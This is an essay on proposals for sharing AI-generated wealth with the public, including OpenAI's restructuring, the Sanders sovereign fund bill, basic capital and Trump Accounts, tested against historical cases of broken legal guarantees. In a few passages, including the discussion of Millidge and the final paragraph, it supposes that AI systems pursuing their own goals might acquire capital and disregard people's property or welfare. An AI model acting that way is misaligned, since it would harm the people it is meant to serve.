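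The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI describes the number of extra shares only as "significant". Taylor announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI risks.

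Suppose, purely for illustration, that the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received nothing until investors had taken out that trillion, and everything afterwards. With 26% of the shares, it gets 26% of every payout. If OpenAI pays out $1 trillion in total, the foundation receives $260 billion, compared with nothing under the old terms. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the foundation receives $2.6 trillion, compared with $9 trillion. It would receive the same amount under either arrangement at a total payout of about $1.35 trillion. The warrant would narrow the gap at high payouts, but nobody outside can say by how much. So the foundation is better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success, and probably worse off in the extreme case that a windfall clause is meant to cover.

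The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, influenced the outcome. OpenAI dropped its original plan to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business after talks with both offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the terms Delaware obtained, only the foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, the company must put public safety ahead of shareholders' interests, and the attorney general gets advance notice of major governance changes (Mondaq). A foundation committee can also stop a product release, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, but even that commitment is subject to the directors' legal duties.

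These officials could protect the charity's assets and purpose, and could threaten to go to court if OpenAI endangered either. But that did not let them award every citizen a share of the profits. Neither official made OpenAI keep the cap.

Some critics regard the episode as a broken promise. OpenAI had told the public that profits above a certain level would go to a charity, and it withdrew the offer when such profits began to look possible. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Experts and advocates quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* also thought the company could end up controlling the nonprofit that supposedly owned it.

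OpenAI's defenders can describe the same events as a lawful exchange. The nonprofit gave up an uncertain claim on a distant windfall for shares already worth $130 billion. Its board took independent financial advice and approved the terms unanimously, and neither attorney general objected. When a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The cap might have been worth very little if it had prevented OpenAI from raising the money to compete.

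The exchange seems to have been lawful, which makes it a worse precedent for the windfall clause than an open breach would have been. A distributor can sue over a breach, but here the nonprofit agreed to the change. All but one of its directors were also to sit on the company's board, though OpenAI promised that a second would leave that board within a year. The public, which the cap was supposed to benefit, had no vote. A windfall clause would be safer if amending it required the consent of trustees with no connection to the company.

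### Pledges by founders

Founders can make a similar promise with their own shares, without asking other investors to give up anything. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). How reliable such a pledge is depends on its legal form. O'Keefe and colleagues mention two models. The Giving Pledge is a nonbinding promise by billionaires to donate more than half their wealth, while the Founders Pledge binds entrepreneurs to donate part of the proceeds when they sell their shares.

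Anthropic's founders can give away their equity and keep their power over the company. They jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors, which a separate trust controls. Recipients of the donated shares could become very rich but would have little say in what Anthropic does.

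## Is owning AI capital safer than being promised an income?

A promised income lasts only as long as someone keeps paying it. Shares give their owner a legal claim on profits, which a new government can't cancel by cutting a budget. This makes shares seem safer, but the claim still depends on other people honouring it, and a company or a state can make shares nearly worthless without taking them from anyone.

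### What can a citizen do if the money stops?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital, meaning the companies, machines and buildings that produce income. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do nearly all human work.) The table lists the proposals from least control to most and applies each to the citizen of 2046 whose yearly payment has just failed to arrive.

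| Scheme | What she has | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of AI | Appeal to the donors |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Vote for politicians who will tax and regulate the companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | A state that owns shares for her | Vote for politicians who will also use the state's power as a shareholder, even over companies that have moved abroad |
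| Universal basic capital | Shares in her own name | Vote the shares, sue the directors, or sell if the scheme allows it |
| Basic capital with switches | Equipment that she can control directly | Turn it off |

Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ranking is approximate. A state fund that owns a tenth of a company's shares can threaten to replace its directors, while millions of citizens with one share each may never agree on how to vote.

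The last row is closer to a thought experiment than a plan. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment, with a device that let her direct it, shut it down or destroy it. People could then withhold machines as workers now withhold labour. This is the only scheme of the five that gives people a new way to punish a breach, an approach that Chadefaux's work on bargaining over power would support. It would be hard to use, though. One citizen's device could stop only a tiny part of production, so millions would have to act together, and they might depend on the same machines for food and heat. Hackers could turn the devices against everyone. The controllers could also build their next machines without the devices.

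Trammell and Ho think fears about basic income may be too fatalistic. Every rich country already supports large groups whose work it doesn't value highly, above all the elderly. Rich taxpayers could keep paying because each knows that the others support a legal system that punishes cheats. This is a fair reply to the claim that payments must collapse once people stop being useful. But pensioners today have working children who vote and pay tax, and most workers expect to become pensioners. A population of dispensable people, whose cooperation adds little to what the other side can produce alone, would have no such allies.

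If ownership is safer, people could buy shares with their basic income, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital anyway. First, people may save too little because they grew up able to live on wages and trust the state. Second, a large fund can invest more cheaply than small savers, and in private companies that are closed to them. The third reason is the most important here. Widespread ownership protects other people as well as the owner, because it stops a few people from controlling an economy of autonomous machines. Each person would pay only for the protection she herself receives, so people left to themselves would probably buy too little.

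### The American proposals of 2026

The most detailed plan for public ownership is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would have to create new shares and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half of the company's stock. American Action Forum's critique of the bill, *An End to AI Competition*, explains that a company with 100 shares would create another 100, halving every existing owner's percentage.

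Seven commissioners would manage the fund, cast its votes and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint them for five years, with the Senate's consent, from lists that the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House draw up. At most four could belong to one party, but a party that held the presidency and both houses would control every list. With half of the votes, the commissioners could block most shareholder decisions, but they would need at least one other shareholder's support to pass anything.

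*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. Paying each person $20,000 a year at the same rate would require a fund of about $140 trillion.

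However, the bill gives nobody a right to the $1,000. It authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, less the fund's running costs, so Congress would have to vote for the money each year. According to figures in the bill, Alaska's yearly payment from its oil fund fell from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's courts have left the amount to the politicians. If the citizen's payment came from this fund, she would have no shares to vote or sell and could not sue for the payment. Her position would be much like that of someone on a basic income, except that the state would have more power over the companies.

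The fund might also lack the money to pay citizens. It would not be allowed to sell shares to make payouts, so the money would have to come from the dividends that companies pay. Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. If the public's half of the companies were worth $7 trillion and paid $350 billion in dividends, private shareholders would receive the same amount on their half, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. Sanders's office also argues that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. The government would owe nothing, but the fund would shrink, and so would citizens' payments.

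BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor for the bill and no action since it went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will otherwise lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) points out that companies or their shareholders might also challenge such a law as unconstitutional.

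OpenAI has suggested giving up much less. Sam Altman first raised the idea of a government stake with President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. In July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI might hand over 5% of the company and hoped other AI companies would do the same. The talks were at a very early stage, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress. At an assumed valuation of $1 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth about $150 per American, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each person about $7 annually.

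Trump has praised the idea of public shareholding in AI companies but hasn't committed to a version of it. On 5 June he told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported, when people in the industry were talking about stakes of 1% to 5%. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred equity to cash payouts, according to Tom's Hardware. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July, and no AI company had publicly agreed to give the Treasury shares by early December. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. But no formal fund exists, and a president can't create one by executive order, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

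A scheme for children has got further. "Trump Accounts" are investment accounts for Americans under 18, and the government puts $1,000 into the account of each child born from 2025 to 2028 (White House, 2026, *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony*). The Treasury had opened about 60 million accounts by October, and its new rules let charities add shares in individual companies (Lake, 2026, *Gwynne Shotwell's $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). On 25 November SpaceX, which also develops AI, promised one share to every active account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match the gift (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). At October's price of about $165, the two shares in each account would be worth about $330.

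This is universal basic capital on a very small scale, and much of it has so far only been pledged. It also leaves out adults, including the citizen, who was thirty in 2026.

### Selling shares to the whole world

Nick Bostrom, who first proposed the windfall clause, has since suggested relying on ordinary investment. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies develop advanced AI under government safety rules and sell shares to investors from any country, including foreign governments, pension funds and individuals. He compares this with a secret national project like the one that built the atomic bomb, and with an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. Open investment would need fewer new institutions than either, because company law and stock exchanges already exist. A country that owned part of the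 leading AI company would also have less reason to fear its success.

Bostrom's plan could make AI shares safer to own because the owners would be numerous and varied. A government that cancelled one poor citizen's benefit might face no consequences, but one that confiscated the savings of foreign states and its own pension funds would make powerful enemies. However, people get a stake only if they have money to invest, and most have very little, so somebody would still have to give them shares.

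### How a stake shrinks without anyone seizing it

When companies raise money by creating new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller percentage of the company. Suppose the public receives 5% of an AI company, and new issues cut that percentage by a fifth every year. The public would own 4% after one year and about 0.5% (5% × 0.8¹⁰) after ten, even though nobody had broken a promise or taken any of its shares.

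Whether this makes the public poorer depends on the price of the new shares. If the company is worth $1 trillion and sells new shares at their full value, the public's stake is worth $50 billion before and after each sale, because the buyers' cash adds to the company's value. After ten such years, the new money alone would have raised the company's value to $9.3 trillion, and the public's 0.5% would still be worth $50 billion. The public loses money only if the company gives shares away or sells them for less than they are worth, for example to its own managers. But a lasting share of AI wealth is measured as a percentage, and in either case the public's percentage of the company and its votes has fallen by nine tenths.

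The Sanders bill prevents this by requiring a company to give the fund one new share for every new share it issues to anyone else. That would keep the public's stake at 50%, but at a high cost to the other owners. If a company raised $100 billion, the fund would own half of the new money, so $50 billion would pass from the existing private shareholders to the public. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and lenders get paid before shareholders, including the fund.

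People can own shares in a company without having much say in how it is run. Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX No. 2 exec donates $320 million of stock to Trump Accounts*, noted that the SpaceX shares its president, Gwynne Shotwell, pledged to children's accounts in July carry one vote each. Many technology companies have a second class of shares that gives their founders far more votes. The single share that Anthropic's founders hold is an extreme case. The Sanders bill addresses this problem by taking half of every class of share. Without such a rule, the public could own a large part of a company and still have no way to object if it stopped paying dividends.

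A company can also move its profits out of reach. It might pay enormous fees for patents or computing power to a second company that its insiders own, or let the second company launch the next product. O'Keefe and colleagues faced this difficulty with the windfall clause. Under the Sanders bill, an AI company that reincorporated abroad would still count as American if its old shareholders held more than half of the new parent, unless it had substantial business in its new country. The bill would be harder to apply to a new company that the same engineers founded abroad.

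Finally, a government can tax the shares it has given people. If shares return 5% a year and the state imposes an annual tax of 4% of their value, it takes four fifths of the income, even though the owner still holds the shares. A legislature that would cut a basic income could usually pass such a tax just as easily. Ownership offers more protection if rich and influential people hold the same shares, because they would fight a tax on everyone's shares to protect their own. They would have less reason to fight a tax on a special class of "citizen shares" that they didn't hold.

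### Will new capital leave old owners behind?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that shareholders could keep every legal right and still lose their place in the economy. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) compares human owners of capital with Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned the most valuable capital when industry arrived. But factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and the people who built them grew rich much faster than people who collected rent from farms. In Britain, few aristocrats had their land confiscated, but their estates became a smaller part of a much larger economy. Millidge expects AI to create new capital even faster, and he expects AI systems and the people closest to them to be best placed to acquire it.

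The usual answer is diversification. An aristocrat's wealth was tied to particular land, but an investor can own a small part of every listed company and will automatically own successful new ones as they list. For example, seven large technology companies grew from just over a fifth of the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American companies, in 2022 to roughly a third by August 2026 (Zuckerman, 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Someone who bought an index fund in 2022 shared in that growth without having to predict it.

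But diversified owners keep their share of all capital only if they reinvest as much of their returns as other owners do. Suppose all capital earns 20% a year and most owners spend a quarter of that, so total capital grows by 15% a year. A citizen with no wages who spends half her return would see her holdings grow by 10% a year. After twenty years she would be almost seven times as rich, but her share of all capital would have fallen by nearly 60%. People who live on their capital will tend to lose ground to owners too rich to spend much of their returns, and to AI systems that spend nothing on living well.

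An index fund also misses any rise in a company's value before it lists. Anthropic was already worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading in November 2026, and the gains up to then had gone to private investors and staff. A large public fund could buy stakes in companies while they are still private.

Millidge's argument is much stronger against holding a fixed block of shares in today's AI companies than against holding a broad fund that reinvests. It is also a stronger argument that people would lose power than that they would become poor. Someone with a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy may live very comfortably, as long as the owners of the rest keep respecting her property. Whether AI systems would respect it is a separate question.

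### Why most schemes restrict sales

Between 1992 and 1994 the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which people could exchange for shares in state companies or sell immediately. Prices were rising very fast and many employers were paying wages late, so many people sold their vouchers for a few dollars. Others handed them to investment funds, some of which disappeared with the money. Company managers and well-connected investors collected large holdings, and within a few years most Russians had little or nothing left from a programme that had treated everyone equally.

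The reformers had allowed sales on purpose. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who advised the government, argued in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that people who needed cash should be able to sell, and that companies would perform better with large owners who could discipline the managers. The vouchers also get blamed for more than they caused. Some of Russia's richest businessmen acquired their oil and metals companies through a separate 1995 scheme in which banks lent the government money against shares in those companies, so a ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented those acquisitions.

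People could have the same reason to sell AI shares. A person who loses her job in 2035 and can't pay the rent will sell her stake for whatever she can get, perhaps just before it becomes her only possible income. Trammell and Ho note that a basic capital scheme might limit sales for this reason, and that a basic income scheme might stop people from borrowing against future payments. According to California Insider, Trump Accounts block withdrawals only until the year a child turns 18, so an eighteen-year-old could then sell too early, as the Russian sellers did.

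A person who can't sell her shares can't get her money out of a failing company or move it beyond the reach of a government she distrusts. Restrictions on selling would therefore undo the main advantage of paying people up front. A reasonable compromise would let owners exchange one diversified investment for another, including foreign ones, but let them withdraw only the income.

### Would a public stake protect the companies from the public?

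A government that owns part of an AI company makes money when the company grows and may lose money when it regulates the company. Even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that the government might hesitate to enforce safety rules that reduced the value of its investment. NOTUS added that a stake would arguably strengthen the case for a bailout. The timing of OpenAI's offer added to these concerns, because the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer was a political move to win favour with the administration.

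For small stakes, the financial part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because the federal government already taxes company profits at 21% and so has long had a reason to want profitable companies. A 5% stake adds modestly to that. A personal or political relationship may matter more than the money. If officials hold shares in one AI company and not in its rivals, they have a reason to favour it with contracts and approvals. Weak oversight makes such favouritism easier. Fortune (2026) found that the rescue fund Congress created in 2008 had its own inspector general and an oversight panel, while the Trump administration's growing collection of corporate stakes has neither.

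Supporters answer that ownership can give the public influence it would otherwise lack. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, see the question as whether people get any real say in how a few companies reshape work and public debate. The Sanders bill would let the fund's board representatives put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The bill also forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, though a later Congress could still pay for one from taxes. But putting welfare and safety first might reduce the profits that fund everyone's payments, and American Action Forum doubts that people pursuing the same goals on the boards of rival companies could avoid coordinating.

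The objection becomes much more serious if the public stake pays large dividends. If people received $1,000 a year, most could support a safety rule that cut AI profits by a third. If AI dividends were most of their income, the same rule would feel like a pay cut, and they would complain to politicians. They would then have a reason not to use one of their last forms of leverage, the power to halt or slow deployment.

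Spreading the investments would reduce this danger. Norway's fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies around the world, so Norwegian politicians gain little by protecting any one of them. An American fund could take AI shares and gradually exchange them for a similar mix, which would also answer much of Millidge's argument. But it would have to give up most of its votes in the AI companies. The Sanders bill keeps those votes and is designed to hold the shares permanently.

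## How have legal guarantees fared when their beneficiaries lost power?

Whether people own shares or receive a promised income, they depend on laws that a government can change. The usual remedy is to put the promise in a constitution, but somebody still has to make the government keep it. Once the people protected by some well-known guarantees could no longer resist much, governments broke those guarantees, sometimes paying compensation. Yet rich countries still pay hundreds of millions of people who no longer work.

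### Why would a constitution bind anyone?

James Madison, one of the main designers of the US Constitution, doubted that a list of rights could protect a weak group from a strong one. In 1788 he told Thomas Jefferson that majorities in every state had violated these "parchment barriers". As Levinson (2011) explains in *Parchment and Politics*, Madison had more hope for rights that protect the majority against its own officials, because a breach would alert people who were strong enough to punish it. He assumed that the majority would always have most of the physical and political power. If AI takes that power away from the majority, most people will belong to the kind of weak group that Madison doubted a list of rights could protect.

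Courts alone don't solve the problem. Levinson, borrowing a question from the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson, asks why "people with money and guns" obey "people armed only with gavels."

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that officials respect limits when enough citizens would act together against a breach. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a country has two regions, East and West, and the government is thinking of cancelling a payment worth 3 a year to the East. Resisting, by striking or refusing to pay taxes, costs a region 1. The government will back down if both regions resist, but not if only one does.

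| What the regions do | Result for the East | Result for the West |
|---|---|---|
| Both resist | −1 | −1 |
| Only the East resists | −4 | 0 |
| Only the West resists | −3 | −1 |
| Neither resists | −3 | 0 |

If this could happen only once, the West would do nothing, because it would lose 1 by resisting and gain nothing. The East would expect this and not resist either, so the government would keep the money.

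The regions can do better if the government might turn on either of them in any year. They could agree to defend each other and to deny future help to a region that stands aside. If the West stood aside now, it might lose 3 every year from next year on. If it values each year at nine tenths of the year before, that loss is worth 27 today, so it should be willing to give up 1 to help the East. If the government expects both regions to resist, it will leave the payment alone, and neither region will have to give up anything.

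This works only if the regions agree on what counts as a breach. The East may regard a smaller payment as theft while the West regards it as sensible budgeting. A written constitution helps by setting a limit that both can see, so that each can expect the other to act when the government exceeds it. Game theorists call such a limit a focal point, and Myerson's *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria* explains the foundations of political institutions in the same way.

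The government can also try to divide the regions. If it takes 3 from the East and gives 1 of those to the West, the West gains from the breach as long as it trusts the government not to take from it next. Weingast argues that citizens find it hard to overcome such differences of interest without something to coordinate them.

Above all, the resistance has to hurt the government. Suppose machines replace the East's workers and the government stops caring whether they strike. If the government backs down only when both regions can hurt it, it can now take from either. If the West has become strong enough to stop the government alone, the West is safe, but it has no reason to help defend a region that can't return the favour. The East loses its payment in both cases, and a more clearly worded constitution would not help. Grossman (2002), in *Constitution or Conflict?*, reaches a similar result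 with a different model. If one side would have a big advantage in a civil conflict, the two sides may be unable to design a self-enforcing constitution, meaning one that each side keeps because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

Levinson gives several other reasons why political arrangements last. Parties that expect to take turns in power may both want independent courts. Lawyers, lobbyists and officials build careers around existing rules and then defend those rules. Some programmes create their own supporters, as Social Security, the American state pension system, did. People also get used to existing arrangements. Levinson suggests that rules about who decides tend to outlast rules about who gets what, because a group that loses one decision may still hope to win the next. In a reply to Levinson, the law professor Josh Chafetz adds that people may obey a constitution because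 they feel a moral duty to their community.

The four cases below test these ideas, but they are not a random sample. Three are American, and they are famous partly because the promise failed. People who are paid on time have no reason to sue, so court cases probably make guarantees look weaker than they are.

### Treaty land in Oklahoma

In the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that it would take none of their shared reservation unless three quarters of the adult men living there signed an agreement. The Plains Apache joined them on the reservation under a separate treaty. The three-quarters rule was the kind of clear line that Weingast's argument requires, since anyone could count signatures.

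Over the next 25 years the tribes lost most of their means to resist. White hunters wiped out the bison, Congress imposed strict rations, and many tribes on the western frontier starved, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)*. In 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with Native American nations. When federal commissioners arrived in 1892 to buy the land, their chairman, David Jerome, told the tribes that "Congress has full control of you".

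The commissioners collected 456 signatures, which looked like enough because a federal official certified that there were only 562 adult men. But the Interior Department later found records of 639 men aged 21 or over, which left the agreement 23 signatures short, or 87 short if men became adults at 18. The tribes also complained that interpreters had lied to them about the terms. In 1900 Congress approved the sale anyway, in a section added to a bill about a reservation in Idaho. It changed some of the terms without asking the tribes to agree.

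Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had the power to break the treaty and that judges could not question its motives. The Court said that if the tribes had been injured, they should appeal to Congress. It didn't examine whether enough men had signed, because it considered the answer irrelevant. It even treated the tribes' weakness as a source of federal power, reasoning that their dependence on the government gave it a duty to protect them, and that this duty gave it authority over their land.

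The tribes waited more than fifty years for compensation. In 1946 Congress created a commission to hear such claims. The commission found that the land had been worth $2 an acre in 1900, when the government paid about 98 cents, and in 1957 it awarded the tribes $2,067,166. In *United States v. Kiowa, Comanche & Apache Tribes of Indians* (1958), the United States Court of Claims upheld the award but allowed no interest. Simple interest at 5% a year would have nearly quadrupled the award. According to the Department of the Interior (1959), $1,860,449 remained after lawyers' fees for about 8,000 people, or roughly $230 each.

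The Sioux won more money for the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the United States took in 1877 despite an 1868 treaty. In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million plus about $88 million in interest. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, and the unclaimed fund has grown to more than $2 billion, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. A legal claim based on a broken treaty can therefore last a century, but in both cases the stronger side decided when its courts would hear the claim, and it offered money and kept the land.

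### The samurai's stipends

Japan's samurai were in a stronger position and got better terms. Under the old regime, samurai families received hereditary stipends, mostly in rice, in return for military and other service. The government that took power in 1868 inherited these payments, which soon made up roughly a third of its spending. In 1873 it introduced conscription, and an army made up largely of commoners began to take over the samurai's military role. In 1876 it replaced the stipends with government bonds.

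The government converted the smallest stipends into bonds worth 14 years' income at 7% interest, and the largest into bonds worth 5 years' income at 5%. The interest nominally replaced about 98% of the poorest samurai's yearly income and 25% of the richest's, although the government had already cut many stipends before converting them. Inflation then eroded much of what remained, as the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880 while the interest stayed the same. Many poorer samurai sold their bonds, as many Russians later sold their vouchers.

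The samurai were losing their usefulness as soldiers, but they could still revolt, and some did. The largest revolt, in the Satsuma region in 1877, began with more than ten thousand men, and the new conscript army took months to defeat it. The government may have paid as much as it did partly to discourage other samurai from joining revolts. But the officials who set the terms were mostly samurai themselves, so sympathy could also explain some of the generosity.

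The bonds were close to an up-front payment because they left recipients with something they could sell. Those who kept their bonds still depended on the government to keep the currency sound. The samurai could also take up other work, and many became officials, police officers and teachers, an option that people displaced by AI from nearly every occupation would not have.

### Social Security and Alaska's dividend

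The Kiowa and the samurai had both lost power before their guarantees failed. Because American retirees and Alaskans had not lost power, their cases show how much the law alone protects a regular payment.

Ephram Nestor moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid Social Security taxes for about 19 years. In 1955 he began receiving $55.60 a month. The government deported him the next year because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal, and it stopped his pension under a 1954 law. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, and he received no compensation. The Court held that his contributions had not bought him a property right, because Congress had kept the power to change the programme when creating it. It said Congress could not withdraw benefits for a wholly arbitrary reason, but it did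 not think this reason was arbitrary.

Every American retiree has the same weak legal claim that Nestor had, yet Congress has never treated retirees in general as it treated him, a deported man without a vote. When Social Security ran short of money in 1983, Congress raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, but gradually enough to spare everyone who had already retired. Since retirees' legal claim is no stronger than Nestor's was, something besides the law must be protecting them.

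Alaskans can vote, but their dividend from the state's oil wealth has shrunk. In 1976 they amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid residents an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, under a formula set by state law. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the dividend money. He said the veto was needed to protect future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the state to make nearly $1.4 billion available (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*).

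In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs, holding that politicians could decide through the ordinary budget process whether to spend the Alaska Permanent Fund's earnings. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve tax revenue for a special purpose, with certain exceptions, and the court found that the 1976 amendment creating the fund made no exception for its earnings. The Alaska Department of Law concluded that the legislature's further cut to the dividend in 2017 was also constitutional. Wielechowski complained that the governor could now ignore a law requiring the dividend, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*.

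In 2026 the legislature set the dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Keithley (2026), who opposes the cuts, estimates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* that the formula, which is still in force, would have produced about $3,900. Alaskans have received no compensation for the difference.

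Alaska has no state income tax, so politicians who paid the full dividend would have to find about $1.8 billion elsewhere. Keithley argues that 80% of families would lose less from the alternatives, a new tax or deeper spending cuts, than they do now from a smaller dividend. But either alternative would require an unpopular vote, while a smaller dividend needs only a line in the budget. Because recipients also use the state's schools and roads, they disagree about whether the state has broken a promise. Without agreement on what counts as a violation, they don't begin the kind of joint resistance Weingast describes.

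The fund itself has survived because the constitution protects its principal. Anyone designing an AI dividend could also protect the payment by writing it and its formula into the constitution. Politicians would then have to break a more visible rule to cut the payment, though voters would still have to care enough to punish them.

### Why do rich countries keep paying people who don't work?

The record of pensions and disability benefits is much more encouraging. Rich countries spend an average of about 8% of national income on public pensions, and Italy spends nearly twice that. Nearly half of American men over 65 were in the labour force in 1950, but only about one in six was by 1990. Congress repeatedly raised pensions over those decades, and poverty among the elderly fell from about 35% in 1959 to about 12% in 1990. If governments supported people only for their work, pensions should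 have shrunk instead.

How reassuring this record is about AI depends on whether the reasons the payments continue would still apply if most people, not just the old and the ill, were economically dispensable.

Voting is an obvious reason. In recent presidential elections, about three quarters of Americans over 65 have voted, compared with about half of those under 25. A dispensable population could outvote the controllers by a huge margin, so on paper this protection would grow stronger. But an election decides only who holds office, and the winners still need companies, officials and security forces to carry out their decisions. These may depend on AI that somebody else controls. The vote is also itself a legal guarantee, and Southern states took it from most Black citizens after Reconstruction despite the Constitution. So voting would protect people only as long as someone with power had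 a reason to respect the result.

Retirees also have families. A working woman who votes to keep her father's pension may be saving herself the cost of supporting him. People with severe intellectual disabilities often can't work, organise or vote, but their parents and siblings campaign for them. If AI put the daughter out of work too, however, neither she nor her father could help the other. The people who controlled the AI would also have families, but those families would include only a small part of the population.

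Most workers also expect to become pensioners themselves, and any of them could become disabled. Each generation pays on the understanding that the next will do the same. The owner of an AI company in 2046 may expect to grow old but never to need a basic income. This reason to pay would remain only for people who could still come to need the support themselves, which might include many engineers and managers but not people with secure fortunes.

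Levinson's point about programmes that create their own supporters would still partly apply. Supermarkets and landlords would lobby for a basic income because their customers and tenants would spend it with them, as long as other companies paid most of the tax. Companies that sold mainly to other companies, or to AI systems, would lobby against it. The payments might last while consumer businesses remained rich and influential.

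Moral norms are the only one of these reasons that doesn't require the recipients, or anyone close to them, to have power. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners enforcing a norm of generosity on one another, much as taxpayers do now, by refusing to cooperate with anyone who doesn't contribute. But they warn that a shock, or a renegotiation among the rich, could end the arrangement, and they know of nobody who proposes to rely on it.

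The strength of such norms is hard to measure because most people who receive support at home also have votes or families. Foreign aid gives a rough idea, since its recipients usually have neither in the donor country. In 2024, official aid was about 0.33% of the rich donor countries' combined national income, and some of it served the donors' own strategic interests. The same countries spend more than twenty times as much on their own pensioners.

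The gap would matter a great deal even if AI made the economy much larger. If output grew tenfold and controllers gave the rest of the population 8% of it, as governments now give pensioners, people would receive the equivalent of 80% of today's output, which is more than American households consume now. If controllers gave 0.33%, as governments now give in foreign aid, people would receive about 3% of today's output, and most could not live on it. Controllers could keep people comfortable at little cost to themselves, but might leave them destitute if they saw them as foreigners rather than as elderly relatives.

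Norms can also collapse. Germany had one of the world's oldest welfare states when the Nazi government began killing disabled people in 1939. Its propaganda had described them as a burden on productive citizens. Officials murdered about 70,000 people in gas chambers. Hitler halted that part of the programme in August 1941, after protests by relatives and churchmen, but the killing continued by other means. The protests had some effect because the regime still wanted the protesters' support during the war.

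In all these examples, the stronger party was human. Even the officials who took the Kiowa's land belonged to a society that later felt some obligation to pay for it. People who control AI, or their children, might feel a similar obligation. AI systems pursuing their own goals might feel none, and we can't tell from the history of treaties, stipends or pensions whether they would.

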